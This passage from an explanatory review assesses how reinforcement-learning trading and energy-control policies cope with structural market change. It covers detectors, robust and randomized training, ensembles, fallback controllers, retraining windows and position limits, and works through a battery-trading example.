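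PPO, which uses a single policy, had drawdowns of 58–74% across the four markets. Three competing methods that choose among several policies had drawdowns of 32–83%. Having several policies therefore didn't prevent deep losses, which fits the idea that FineFT's protection came from detecting when to use none of its agents.

It is less clear how much of that protection came from detection. On Bitcoin, removing the threshold lowered the return, although the system still beat each of its agents alone. But the system used the conservative policy most of the time, and increasingly so as the test went on. A system that opens few positions and limits the loss on each will usually have smaller drawdowns, even if it stops trading at random times. Qin and colleagues could check this by switching to the conservative policy equally often at random times, and by applying the same 5% limit to the systems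 they compared it with.

The system may also switch often because the VAEs' reference losses come from the data they trained on. A network usually has a higher loss on new data even when nothing has changed, so some of the markets flagged as unfamiliar may have been ordinary. The researchers show one success, when the system closed a BNB position in July 2023 before the price fell, but they give no false-alarm rate.

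The VAEs use only the market's current state, so, like other input detectors, they also miss changes in what follows that state. Qin and colleagues define a market's dynamic as the link between its current state and later price moves, and note that the current state does not reveal this link. If familiar indicators started to precede different price moves, FineFT would keep using the agent it had chosen.

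### From an alarm to its cause

If a detector flags unusually low midday prices, the cause could be new solar farms, a sunny week, a public holiday or a fault in the data feed. Wibowo and colleagues treat identifying an unknown source from interaction data as an open problem.

Using several detectors together can help narrow down the cause of a change. If profit falls but transition errors don't rise, that suggests something like a new fee. When the Texas grid operator removed battery charging from its demand figure, a detector of unfamiliar inputs could have gone off even though day-ahead reserve prices barely changed. Someone who knew the cause would have corrected the input and kept the policy as it was.

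Even a correct diagnosis does not determine whether to retrain the policy, switch to another, stop trading or wait. *When to Retrain (2026)* says that research on detectors often assumes an alarm should trigger adaptation at once. In Han and Qu's experiments, the damage came from this automatic response. On one weather forecast, responding to repeated alarms made a single large error about 12 times larger.

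## Training for changes that history does not contain

A detector raises an alarm only after the market has changed, and a bad policy keeps losing money until someone responds. A developer can instead try to prepare the policy before deployment. The main methods are training it in a wider range of environments, optimizing it for the worst environment in some set, and extending a past trend into the future. All three require an assumption about the coming change, because the price record does not contain it.

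### Randomized training environments

In domain randomization, the developer draws the simulator's settings at random at the start of each training episode. For the one-megawatt-hour battery, one setting could be the amount of solar power. Training only on old prices gives no basis for choosing between the clock rule and the price rule. If half of the episodes take place after solar growth, the clock rule averages −€11 a day and the price rule €38.50, so training favours the price rule.

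The ranking now depends on which changes the developer includes, because the clock rule did better in the fuel crisis. If the changed episodes are a mix of solar growth and fuel crises, the price rule does better overall only when solar growth makes up more than about 42% of them.

Random settings can also be unrealistic. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents to heat and cool a simulated building. For some agents, they shifted the average temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine by random amounts. They tested all the agents in normal Arizona weather and in five kinds of extreme weather, such as a drought and a cold snap. Agents trained only on normal weather did 8% better in normal weather than those trained on random weather. They also did better in extreme weather, where the agents trained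 on random weather only matched a fixed-rule controller. Jang and colleagues suspect that much of the random weather was too unrealistic to learn from.

Their own method searches for weather where the agent's estimate of its future reward is most uncertain, and penalizes weather far from normal. It beat ordinary PPO by 9% in normal weather and by 3% over all six kinds of weather, so its gain in extreme weather must have been below 3%.

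Training on a wide range of conditions also makes a test less demanding. In *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem*, de Mars (2022) trained PPO policies to decide a day ahead which power plants to switch on in each half-hour. A search program simulated the cost of the policy's suggestions and chose the cheapest. In problems with up to 100 plants, the combination cut operating costs by up to 1.4% compared with a standard optimization method.

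Wind met up to 58% of demand on the training days, but only 3% to 37% on the 20 test days. Both sets of days came from 2016–2019. De Mars used data from a single wind farm, which kept the average wind share roughly constant while Britain's rose, so the data contained little of the structural change. The power plants stayed the same too. A day with 58% wind is unusual in such a system, whereas a country that gets 58% of its electricity from wind every year would have different plants and prices.

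The simulator's assumptions matter most on the windiest days. In the main experiments, a surplus of electricity cost as much as a shortage, $10,000 per megawatt-hour. De Mars notes that a real operator could handle a surplus much more cheaply, for example by turning down wind turbines. A policy trained in this simulator would spend too much to avoid surpluses, no matter how many windy days its training included.

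### Simulated prices and stress events

A trading policy needs future prices as well as future weather. A developer could calculate them by ranking power plants from cheapest to most expensive, as in the earlier example where solar lowered the midday price from €100 to €60 and then to about zero. Repeating this for every recorded hour of demand and weather, at each level of solar capacity, would produce one price series per level for the policy to train on.

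Published tests of trading policies trained this way seem to be rare. The calculation would also have to include other batteries, or the policy would train on a bigger gap between midday and evening prices than it would find in a market like California's. More realistic training conditions don't guarantee a better policy, since SustainGym's gas plant agents did worse after training with wind, even when the test included wind.

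A simpler option is to add artificial shocks to real prices. In the New York battery study, Chen and colleagues added disturbances to prices, demand and carbon emissions in the later stages of training, at a rate of 5% and then 10%, sized using 2012–2017 data. They scored each saved version of the policy on profit and on performance under stress, then kept the one whose lower score was highest.

A variant trained differently made $9.71 per two-week window during the lockdown, about half as much as the chosen policies. But its training differed in more than one way, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the chosen policies' higher earnings to the stress events.

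### Scenarios that do not match the record

*Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (Bendatu and Lu, 2026) generates stress scenarios for a policy that rebalances a share portfolio daily. For each training day, the system finds earlier days with similar economic and market conditions. Its scenarios are the returns it estimated for the days that followed them. The policy's reward is its portfolio's average return over these scenarios, minus penalties for very bad outcomes and trading costs.

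This creates a problem for PPO's critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Its training target is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Here the reward comes from the scenarios, but the next state comes from the historical record. Suppose a portfolio gained 1% on a day in the record but loses 5% on average in the scenarios for that day. The critic then trains on a 5% loss followed by the state of a portfolio that has just gained 1%, a sequence found in neither the scenarios nor the record.

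To reduce the mismatch, Bendatu and Lu also calculate the state that would have followed the average scenario. The new target is

reward + δ × [(1 − β) × V(recorded next state) + β × V(scenario next state)],

where V is the critic's estimate, δ is the discount factor and β sets the mix. Setting β to 1 removes the recorded state altogether, but it also replaces the whole range of scenarios with their average, which introduces a different error.

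The experiments used 31 sets of about 10–20 American shares or funds each, with training data from 2009–2017 and test data from 2020–2023. The table shows medians for each group.

| Group | Sharpe ratio, ordinary PPO | Sharpe ratio, with scenarios | Maximum drawdown, ordinary PPO | Maximum drawdown, with scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-volatility shares | 0.615 | 0.782 | 41.6% | 23.8% |
| Low-volatility shares | 0.079 | 0.641 | 33.7% | 16.4% |
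| General shares | 0.435 | 0.900 | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Market funds | 0.492 | 1.004 | 37.0% | 17.9% |

Drawdowns roughly halved, but for the high-volatility shares the Calmar ratio (annual return divided by maximum drawdown) fell from 1.13 to 0.70, so returns probably fell proportionally more than the drawdown.

Nearly all the protection came from the scenario rewards. Across all groups, they reduced the median maximum drawdown from 38.1% to 18.1% on their own, and the complete system reduced it to 17.9%. Correcting the mismatch mainly improved the Sharpe ratio, from 0.647 to 0.805. That improvement depended heavily on β. For the high-volatility shares, the Sharpe ratio was 0.74 with β at 0, 0.53 at 0.25, 0.78 at 0.5 and 0.52 at 0.75. A tradeoff between two kinds of error should give a smoother curve, so the peak at 0.5 may be partly luck.

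The scenarios still depend on history. The system flagged March 2020 as unlike any shock in its training data and used the most similar earlier days instead. Even so, it had smaller drawdowns than its rivals in that crash. But if an electricity trader used this method after solar growth, the most similar earlier days might be a few sunny holidays when midday prices were low but the rest of the market was unchanged.

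### Optimizing for the worst case

Worst-case training doesn't require the developer to say how likely each change is. The developer specifies a set 𝒫 of transition models, and training looks for the policy with the best result under the least favourable one:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ],

where J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when transitions follow model P. A Markov decision process with such a set is called a robust MDP.

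Suppose the battery's owner must choose one daily schedule before knowing which market will apply. In the old market, electricity costs €30 at 3 a.m., €60 at 1 p.m. and €50 in the evening. After solar growth, the prices at those times are €55, €10 and €70. If the battery is 90% efficient, the daily profits are as follows:

| Schedule | Old market | After solar growth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
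| Buy at 3 a.m., sell at 1 p.m. | €24 | −€46 | −€46 |
| Buy at 3 a.m., sell in the evening | €15 | €8 | €8 |
| Buy at 1 p.m., sell in the evening | −€15 | €53 | −€15 |

The worst-case objective selects the schedule that buys at 3 a.m. and sells in the evening, because that schedule earns at least €8 in either market. In the old market it earns €9 a day less than selling at 1 p.m., so the protection costs about €3,300 for each year the market doesn't change.

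An owner who knew the probability of solar growth could earn more on average. Selling at 1 p.m. has the highest expected profit if that probability is below about 14%, and buying at 1 p.m. has the highest if it is above 40%. The worst-case objective leads to the same choice whether the probability is 1% or 90%.

### Choosing the set

Researchers usually define the set by its distance from a model P₀ of the training environment:

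𝒫(ε) = { P : D(P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a)) ≤ ε for every state s and action a }.

D measures the difference between two probability distributions, and the robustness budget ε is the largest difference allowed. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training. A larger ε allows bigger changes and produces more cautious policies.

A large set can still be of little use if it allows changes in every direction. Suppose each of the battery's three prices may rise or fall by up to x euros. In the worst case, buying at 3 a.m. earns 24 − 1.9x euros if the battery sells at 1 p.m. and 15 − 1.9x euros if it sells in the evening, so selling at 1 p.m. stays €9 ahead for any x. Once x exceeds about €12.60, every schedule that uses the battery loses money in the worst case, and the best choice is to leave it idle.

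But x has to be at least €50 to include the €50 fall in the midday price. A set that wide contains solar growth along with many harmful changes that nobody expects, so the battery stays idle and misses the €53 a day it could have earned. To prepare for solar growth, the developer would have to specify that midday prices are likely to fall relative to evening prices.

Some distance measures exclude certain changes. Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if the new model allows an outcome that the old one ruled out. If midday prices in P₀ always lie between €40 and €80, a KL set of any finite size can include models where €40 is more common, but not models where the price can fall to €10.

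### Robust training for buildings

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, use two other kinds of set. In a contamination set, the next state follows P₀ with probability 1 − ρ and can be anything with probability ρ. If the worst possible state has a value of zero, the training target becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) × (expected value of the next state under P₀).

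This is the same as ordinary training with a lower discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and ρ is 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the horizon shrinks from about 100 steps to about nine. With hourly steps, a battery's €54 sale ten hours after charging would count as only €17, so a policy trained this way would not pay €30 to charge. The formula makes the policy more short-sighted but gives it no information about which change to expect.

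The other kind of set uses total variation, which in effect lets up to a share ρ of the probability move from the best next states to the worst one.

Qu and colleagues tested both on SustainGym's building task, where several agents jointly control the heating and cooling. If each agent prepared for its own worst case, their cautious actions could conflict, so they trained all the agents against the worst case for the whole team. They used three standard ways of combining the agents' value estimates. VDN adds the estimates, QMIX combines them so that a higher individual value never lowers the team's, and QTRAN learns the team's value separately. The robust agents trained in one environment, while an earlier method, GroupDR, trained on several and optimized for the worst of them.

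The table shows average normalized returns after a change of both climate and season.

| Training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

Total-variation training raised the return by 9–42%. Only the gain with VDN clearly exceeded the random variation across five training runs, and GroupDR did almost as well with VDN. When only the season changed, the gains were 2–6%.

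Robust training did not always reduce performance in the original environment, and in several cases improved it. Qu and colleagues suggest that it also reduces errors caused by each agent seeing only part of the building. Robust training causes a loss like the battery's €9 a day when the ordinary policy is already the best one for normal conditions, but trained networks often fall short of that.

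If the test environment is in the set, the method guarantees that the team's actual value is at least as high as its calculated worst-case value. Whether the environment is in the set depends on ρ, which Qu and colleagues chose by training in one environment and validating in two others. A trader with prices from only one regime would have no such examples of change for tuning ρ. Setting ρ too high can also do harm. In a test on the video game StarCraft II, the robust agents' advantage first grew with ρ and then shrank.

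### A budget that grows during training

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small robustness budget and increase it as training progresses. Their method, DR-SPCRL, uses KL sets. After each round of training, the budget changes according to

ε_new = ε − λ × [ γβ/(1 − γ) + 2α(ε − ε_target) ].

Here β is an estimate of how much the current policy's worst-case value falls when the budget grows, averaged over recent data. The constant α sets how strongly the rule moves the budget towards its target, and λ sets the step size. When β is high, the budget grows slowly or shrinks.

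The budget stops changing when the bracket is zero, which happens at

ε = ε_target − γβ / [2α(1 − γ)].

If robustness keeps reducing performance, the budget can therefore settle below its target, and the final policy will have been trained on a smaller set than the designer wanted.

Satheesh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with random actions, noisy sensors and altered physics. They report an average improvement of 24.1% over the other training methods. The table shows average returns for PPO-based agents when physical properties varied by up to 50%, the largest change they tested.

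| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Large fixed budget | Domain randomization | DR-SPCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 386 | 478 | 448 | 935 |
| Walker2d | 611 | 293 | 368 | 636 |
| Humanoid | 127 | 128 | 132 | 215 |
| Hopper | 416 | 267 | 313 | 474 |

Training with a large fixed budget from the start was worse than no robust training for two of the four robots. DR-SPCRL had the highest average for each robot, but its lead over ordinary PPO exceeded the uncertainty across five runs only for HalfCheetah.

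Part of the improvement may come from better training in general. On Walker2d, DR-SPCRL's lead over ordinary PPO was 24% when physical properties varied by up to 10%, but only 4% when they varied by up to 50%. Its lead on Hopper also shrank slightly. If the method mainly protected against large changes, these leads should have grown with the size of the change.

Other robust methods have had trouble with changing physics. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) varied gravity and wind for one simulated robot and body shape for another in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than 60 tasks. A method designed to handle changing dynamics did much worse in both cases than under constant conditions.

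### CVaR and a different distribution

A developer might also train a policy to avoid bad outcomes in the existing data, for example by maximizing CVaR, the average result in the worst cases.

Suppose the battery's daily profit in the old market is normally distributed with a standard deviation of €50, whether it sells at 1 p.m. or in the evening. Selling at 1 p.m. earns €24 a day on average and selling in the evening earns €15, so the worst 5% of days average −€79 and −€88 respectively. CVaR is therefore better for selling at 1 p.m., which loses €46 a day after solar growth.

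Maximizing CVaR is a form of worst-case optimization, because CVaR at 5% equals the lowest average profit under any reweighting of the training outcomes that makes none of them more than 20 times as likely. It can therefore protect a policy if bad days already in the data become more common. If the training years included enough sunny holidays with very low midday prices, CVaR might have favoured the evening sale. But it gives no weight to an outcome that never occurred in training.

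This limitation may be one reason why PPO trained to optimize CVaR had almost as deep a drawdown as plain PPO in the PJM study's second test.

### Extending a trend

Some changes arrive gradually enough to forecast. In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak and colleagues optimize a policy for its predicted future performance instead of its past average:

1. For each past period, estimate what a candidate policy would have earned, even if a different policy was in use at the time.
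2. Fit a curve to these estimates over time.
3. Extend the curve to the period in which the policy will run.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the predicted value, and repeat.

The method doesn't need a model of the environment or of how it changes. Estimating what a policy would have earned is usually difficult, but for a small battery the developer can do it by replaying the recorded prices.

Suppose that over three years of solar growth, the battery would have had these average daily profits.

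| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Forecast for year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 3 a.m., sell at 1 p.m. | €24 | €16 | €8 | €0 |
| Buy at 1 p.m., sell in the evening | −€15 | −€6 | €3 | €12 |

Training on all three years or on the latest year alone would favour selling at 1 p.m. Only the forecast favours buying at 1 p.m., which becomes the better schedule in year 4 if the trend continues.

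Extending a line also magnifies noise. When the line is fitted to three yearly points, the forecast for the next year has a standard error about 1.5 times the random error in a single year, and the forecast for the year after that has one about 2.2 times as large as that random error. One year of unusually high gas prices could therefore tilt the line enough to reverse the ranking.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak et al., 2020) later added safety guarantees, but only for problems that vary smoothly. Solar capacity grows fairly smoothly, but prices may respond in jumps. In the earlier example of coal and gas plants meeting 35 GW of demand, gas sets the midday price at €100 until solar capacity reaches 15 GW, and then the price drops to €60. If capacity grew from 0 to 5 and then 10 GW over three years, the price record would be flat and the forecast would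 miss the drop. Real markets have many more plants, so prices move in smaller steps. But a new rule can still change how a market works overnight, as in Texas in December 2025, and a trend can reverse, as the spread of negative prices did in California.

*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) forecasts the cause of the change instead of the policy's performance. The method assumes that one or more measurable quantities fully describe how the environment is changing. It predicts their next values from recent, noisy observations, then optimizes the policy in a model of the environment that uses those predictions.

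For the battery, the quantity could be installed solar capacity. If the model also ranked power plants by cost, it could predict the drop to €60 before any such price appeared in the record. In California, a developer would also have had to know to include other companies' batteries, because they were changing the same prices.

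## Limiting losses after deployment

Robust training and trend forecasts prepare a policy only for changes its developer anticipated. If something else changes, the owner can still respond after deployment by switching to another policy, falling back on a simpler controller, retraining, or trading less.

### Averaging and voting

An owner with several policies can average their proposed actions, which mainly reduces the effect of luck in training. Holzer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks*, trained three types of agent ten times each on the 30 Dow Jones shares. When they averaged the three types, returns varied about half as much between runs as they did for a single agent. Averaging three fully independent agents would reduce the variation to 1/√3, or 0.58, of a single agent's, so the effects of luck were largely independent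 across these agents.

Voting among policies suits choices such as buy, sell or wait. If 11 policies are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time. But if a structural change lowers each policy's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, which makes voting less accurate than following any single policy. Policies trained on the same history also tend to make the same errors, so voting helps less even before the change.

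Holzer and colleagues describe trading tasks from the FinRL contests in financial reinforcement learning. To trade shares, they weighted each agent by its recent Sharpe ratio and dropped the weakest. The single agents used PPO, SAC and DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as position sizes.

| System | Cumulative return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, one agent of each type | 62.6% | 9.0% |
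| Ensemble, five of each type | 58.8% | 11.3% |
| Ensemble, ten of each type | 46.9% | 12.3% |
| PPO alone | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| SAC alone | 50.6% | 12.0% |
| DDPG alone | 63.2% | 13.2% |

The paper's headline result, a drawdown reduction of up to 4.17 percentage points, is the difference between the smallest ensemble and DDPG, the worst single agent. That ensemble's drawdown was only about one point smaller than PPO's, and the two larger ensembles had deeper drawdowns than PPO alone. All the agents were retrained on a rolling 30-day window, so the results provide little evidence about frozen policies.

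In a 45-minute Bitcoin test, majority voting gave a drawdown of 0.73%, compared with 0.93–0.98% for single agents. Ensembles with one, three and ten agents of each type had identical results, which suggests that the extra agents of each type voted the same way as the first.

### Selectors that learn from the same history

A selector changes the weights on the policies as the market changes. *MARS* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2025) is the share-trading system on which the PJM study's MARS-DA is based. Ten agents with different risk tolerances each propose trades, and a learned controller sets their weights every day. Fixed rules then cap each holding at 20% of the portfolio, keep some cash in reserve and forbid short selling.

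In the falling market of 2022, the system's maximum drawdown on Dow Jones shares was 16.8%, compared with 19.7% for the index and 17.3% to 46.2% for three rival learned systems. On Hong Kong shares, its drawdown was 32.7%, compared with 41.1% for the index.

The controller may have contributed little to this protection. In 2024, when the market rose, its weights averaged about 35% for the conservative agents, 39% for the neutral ones and 27% for the aggressive ones. The weights moved more from day to day in 2022, when the market fell, but their averages were similar, so overall the controller did not shift towards the conservative agents.

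Chen and colleagues compared the controller with fixed equal weights only for 2024, when fixed weights raised the drawdown from 5.4% to 6.8%. A version with ten identical agents, which amounts to a single policy, had a drawdown of 7.8%. None of the comparisons removed the rules on cash and position size, and every result came from one random seed.

Like the policies it selects, a selector can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. The battery's clock rule and price rule made the same trades on the old prices, so a selector trained on those prices could not learn when to prefer one to the other. Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026) warn in *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* that learned selectors become unreliable in regimes missing from their training data, and often put too much weight on unsuitable policies.

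Their alternative summarizes the latest 22 trading days, finds the three most similar periods on record, and retrieves how each of five policies performed over the five days after each period. A language model then uses this evidence to pick a policy. The table compares this method with keeping one policy throughout and with choosing whichever policy did best over the past five days. Each cell gives the cumulative return, with the maximum drawdown in brackets.

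| Market | One fixed policy | Best over past five days | Similar episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 68% (27%) | 69% (27%) | 71% (26%) |
| Shares | 26% (26%) | 33% (24%) | 34% (26%) |
| Currencies | 3.2% (1.9%) | −0.4% (2.6%) | 4.3% (2.2%) |

The lookup method earned the most in every market, but its drawdown was smaller than the fixed policy's only for cryptocurrency, by one percentage point. The fixed policy is a questionable benchmark. When Asadi and Safabakhsh ran the five policies separately on shares, each returned between 29% and 38%, so keeping any of them should have earned more than the 26% the table reports for the fixed policy. PPO on its own matched the lookup method's Sharpe ratio of 0.96 and had a smaller drawdown, 22%. Each of these results comes from a single run. The results also depended on the choice of language model. With a smaller one, the 4.3% gain on currencies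 became a 5.4% loss.

A selector that looks up similar past days can also mislead a battery owner. After solar growth, the closest match for a day may be an old sunny holiday. The selector would then use evidence from the ordinary working days that followed the holiday, and recommend selling at 1 p.m. because that was profitable on those days.

### Slow and hasty switching

Suppose the battery's owner chooses between two schedules from the worst-case example. Selling at 1 p.m. earns €24 a day in the old market and loses €46 a day after solar growth. Buying at 1 p.m. loses €15 a day in the old market and earns €53 a day after solar growth. Each day the owner uses recorded prices to calculate what each schedule would have earned recently, and follows the one with the higher average. The daily difference between them has a standard deviation of, say, €70.

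With a five-day average, random variation leads the owner to choose the wrong schedule on about 11% of days in the old market, which costs about €1,500 a year at €39 a day. With a 20-day average, the same errors cost about €90 a year. When solar growth arrives overnight, the five-day average typically reverses after two days and the 20-day average after six. Switching four days sooner saves €99 a day, a one-time saving of about €400. The five-day average would be the better choice only if the market changed several times a year.

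A switching margin is another way to avoid needless changes. Asadi and Safabakhsh prove that if every performance estimate is within ε of the truth, and the selector switches only when the estimated advantage exceeds 2ε, a switch never reduces performance. The errors in the two estimates being compared add up to at most 2ε, so some of the estimated advantage must be real.

A structural change breaks the condition on ε. Estimates still based on the old market value the 1 p.m. sale at €24 when it loses €46, an error of €70. Allowing for such an error would require a margin of €140, more than the €99 that switching could gain, so the owner would never switch. Asadi and Safabakhsh report an average estimation error of about 11% on validation data, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error.

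### A learned controller with a guaranteed fallback

A fallback can limit losses without a prediction of which policy will do well. Christianson, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust machine-learned algorithms for efficient grid operation*, tested one, called RobustML, on SustainGym's gas plant. It combines two controllers:

- A neural network, trained on 100 days of data, imitates MPC with a forecast of six 15-minute periods. It takes under two seconds to plan a day, compared with about 45 minutes for MPC itself.
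- A "greedy" controller chooses the cheapest settings for the current period and ignores the cost of ramping later. It needs no training or forecast.

RobustML keeps a running total of what each controller would have cost if it had run the plant alone. The rule has two parameters, ε and δ, and uses D, the largest possible cost of moving from one controller's settings to the other's:

1. Start with the network.
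2. Switch to the greedy controller when its total cost is below δ times the network's, provided that the network's cost since the previous such switch has reached 2D/ε.
3. Return to the network when the greedy controller's total reaches δ times the network's.

Christianson and colleagues prove that the resulting cost C satisfies both

C ≤ (1 + ε + δ) × C_network

and

C ≤ [1 + (1 + ε)/δ] × C_greedy + (1 + 2/ε) × D.

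The ε and δ terms in the first limit follow from RobustML's steps. Switching from the network to the greedy controller and back costs at most 2D, and RobustML makes each round trip only after the network has cost at least 2D/ε, so switching adds at most ε times the network's cost. RobustML uses the greedy controller only while that controller's total cost is below δ times the network's, so those periods add at most δ times the network's cost.

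With both parameters set to 0.1, running the plant costs at most 1.2 times as much as with the network, but it could cost up to 12 times as much as with the greedy controller, plus 21D. With both set to 1, each multiple is 3 and the extra term is 3D. These guarantees are weak for a plant owner, for whom a tripled fuel bill would be a disaster, but they hold for any sequence of weather and demand, including one nobody foresaw.

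The proof assumes that costs are never negative, that D is finite, and that the plant's settings do not affect later demand or weather. It also assumes the plant can switch instantly between any two settings, at a cost, but many real plants have strict ramp limits. A battery trader fits these assumptions poorly. Trading profits can be positive or negative, so a bound stated as a multiple of them doesn't limit losses, and a battery can't jump to the charge level the other controller would have reached.

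In normal conditions, the learned network cut costs by 10–15% compared with the greedy controller. Christianson and colleagues then added random errors to the forecasts. The network remained cheaper under small errors but became much more expensive under large ones. With both parameters at 0.7 or 1, RobustML kept most of the savings when forecasts were good, and its costs were close to or below the greedy controller's when forecasts were bad. With both at 0.1, RobustML also had high costs under large errors, because it kept following the network unless the greedy controller was ten times cheaper.

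When they also added wind, the network's advantage over the greedy controller grew as wind increased to 200 MW, then shrank near 400 MW, about two-thirds of the plant's maximum output. With both parameters at 1, RobustML cost less than either controller at every level of wind. It could do so because each controller did better at different times. This is some of the most direct evidence that a fallback helps as renewables grow, although it concerns the cost of running one simulated plant, not trading profits.

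### A learned correction that cannot change the answer

A stronger guarantee is possible when a conventional method already finds the right answer and learning only speeds it up. *Learning to Clear Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets* (Innocenti Uccini, Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) applies this to households that trade electricity with their neighbours. The households exchange offers repeatedly until they reach an equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own trades. A standard algorithm finds this equilibrium but may need more than a thousand rounds of messages.

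A neural network adds a correction to each round. In round k, the correction is

v_k = ρᵏ × u_k,

where u_k is the network's output, which has a fixed maximum size B, and ρ is slightly below 1. The corrections shrink geometrically, so together they can never exceed B/(1 − ρ). A finite total disturbance can delay the standard algorithm but cannot stop it from converging. The proof works for any network parameters, even badly trained ones, as long as the market has a feasible set of trades.

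The researchers trained the network on simulated markets of ten households, with supply and demand varying by up to 10%. In the most sparsely connected market, the median number of rounds was 238 with the network's correction and 1,419 without it. When supply and demand varied by up to 40%, four times the range in training, the medians were 324 and 1,660. The correction reduced the median by 83% in the first case and 80% in the second.

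Adding or removing one household was harder, because it created groups of neighbours that the network had never trained on. When every household was connected to every other, the correction reduced the median number of rounds from 1,517 to 1,392, but some markets took longer with it. The correction also increases the computing time of each round by 47–97%.

A trader could use such a correction to speed up the calculations inside MPC. It would not fix a price forecast that solar growth had made wrong, because no conventional algorithm converges to tomorrow's price.

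### When to retrain, and on what

The owner of a deployed policy has to decide when to retrain it and which data to use. On a fixed schedule, the owner retrains after a set number of new observations. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) compares such schedules, from frequent retraining to none, on the expectation that retraining less often will save computing time but reduce accuracy. With a rolling window, the owner also drops old data. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) fits electricity price models to a window of the latest 728 days, which moves forward daily. *Feature-Driven Strategies for Trading Wind Power and Hydrogen* (2023) uses a rolling window for a trading policy.

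More frequent retraining does not always increase revenue. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) tested weekly and monthly retraining for bids in the German market for reserve power. Revenue barely changed, and some models did slightly worse. The researchers did not try daily retraining because it would have needed about 30 times the computing resources of monthly retraining. But the test period made up only a seventh of the data, so retraining could add little new information. The result therefore applies mainly to a market that is not changing much.

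The length of the window of past data can matter more. *Optimal Battery Charge Scheduling For Revenue Stacking Under Operational Constraints* (2023) planned a battery's trades on German prices using forecasts based on the past few days or weeks. Average daily profit rose as the window grew to 28 days, but was lower at 42 days. Plans based on short windows copied the quirks of the last few days and had more charging cycles and more days of losses.

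A long training window delays adaptation after a structural change. Suppose the battery's owner retrains every day and chooses whichever of the two schedules earned more on average over the window. The schedule better suited to the new market has the higher average once days after the change make up about 28% of the window. With a 28-day window, this takes eight days, during which the battery loses about €370. With a 728-day window, it takes 206 days and the battery loses nearly €9,500.

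The short window also makes the policy forget older conditions. In July the window contains no winter evenings, and a few weeks after a fuel crisis it contains no days from the crisis. If those conditions return, the owner loses money while the policy relearns them. A developer can instead select training days for their relevance, and *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) uses the data to make that selection. Right after solar growth, however, hardly any past days are relevant.

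Alarm-triggered retraining starts when a detector signals a change, and it can discard all data from before the change. In the earlier CUSUM example, the alarm sounded on the sixth day of losses, leaving six days of new data, enough to tell apart two schedules whose profits differ by €99 a day. If the difference were only €20, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would need about 76 days. Retraining a neural network is likely to take more data than comparing two schedules, because the network has thousands of parameters to fit and the developer must also keep some of the new days for validation.

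False alarms are also more harmful if each one triggers retraining. The owner would replace a policy fitted to years of data with one fitted to a week, even though the market hadn't changed. A cautious compromise is to reduce trading as soon as an alarm goes off, but retrain only when enough new data have accumulated.

### Limits on positions and losses

The simplest way to reduce trading is a position limit. If the battery trades half its capacity, its daily loss after solar growth falls from €46 to €23, but its daily profit before the change also falls, from €24 to €12.

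Some rules tie the position to past losses. In constant proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI), the investor sets a floor F below which the portfolio's value V should not fall, and invests the fraction

w = m × (V − F)/V,

kept between 0 and 1. Suppose V starts at 100, the floor is 80 and m is 3. The investor puts 60% into shares and keeps the rest in cash. If V falls to 90, the share holding drops to 33%, and at 80 it is zero. The floor can still fail if shares lose more than a third of their value before the investor can trade.

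*PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) tested this rule with these settings on American index funds in 2020–2022. For an S&P 500 fund, the rule reduced the maximum drawdown from 34.1% to 21.7%, but turned a 17.6% gain into a 2.8% loss. It sold during the crash of March 2020 and held little when prices recovered.

For a fund of large Nasdaq companies, the drawdown was 36.1% with the rule and 35.6% without it. The rule probably failed to reduce the drawdown because its floor is fixed. Once V reaches 120, the formula puts everything into shares. If V then climbs to 150 and falls to 96, the drawdown is 36% even though V never came near the floor. The floor would have to rise with each new peak to limit drawdown.

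Duong and Huynh's own system limits a learned policy more gently. Its position is 40% of what a PPO policy proposes plus 60% of a target that fixed rules calculate from price trends and expected volatility. In a calm falling market the target is zero, so even if the policy proposes investing everything, the system invests only 40%. On the S&P 500 fund, the system returned 27.6% with a drawdown of 18.5%. A PPO policy trained only on profit held the fund throughout and had its full 34.1% drawdown.

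Duong and Huynh give no results for the fixed rules alone, so the learned part's contribution is unclear. A limit was not always necessary. SAC agents trained only on profit, with no limit, had an average drawdown of 4.7% over five training runs, although their returns were lower.

### A stop that helps and a stop that hurts

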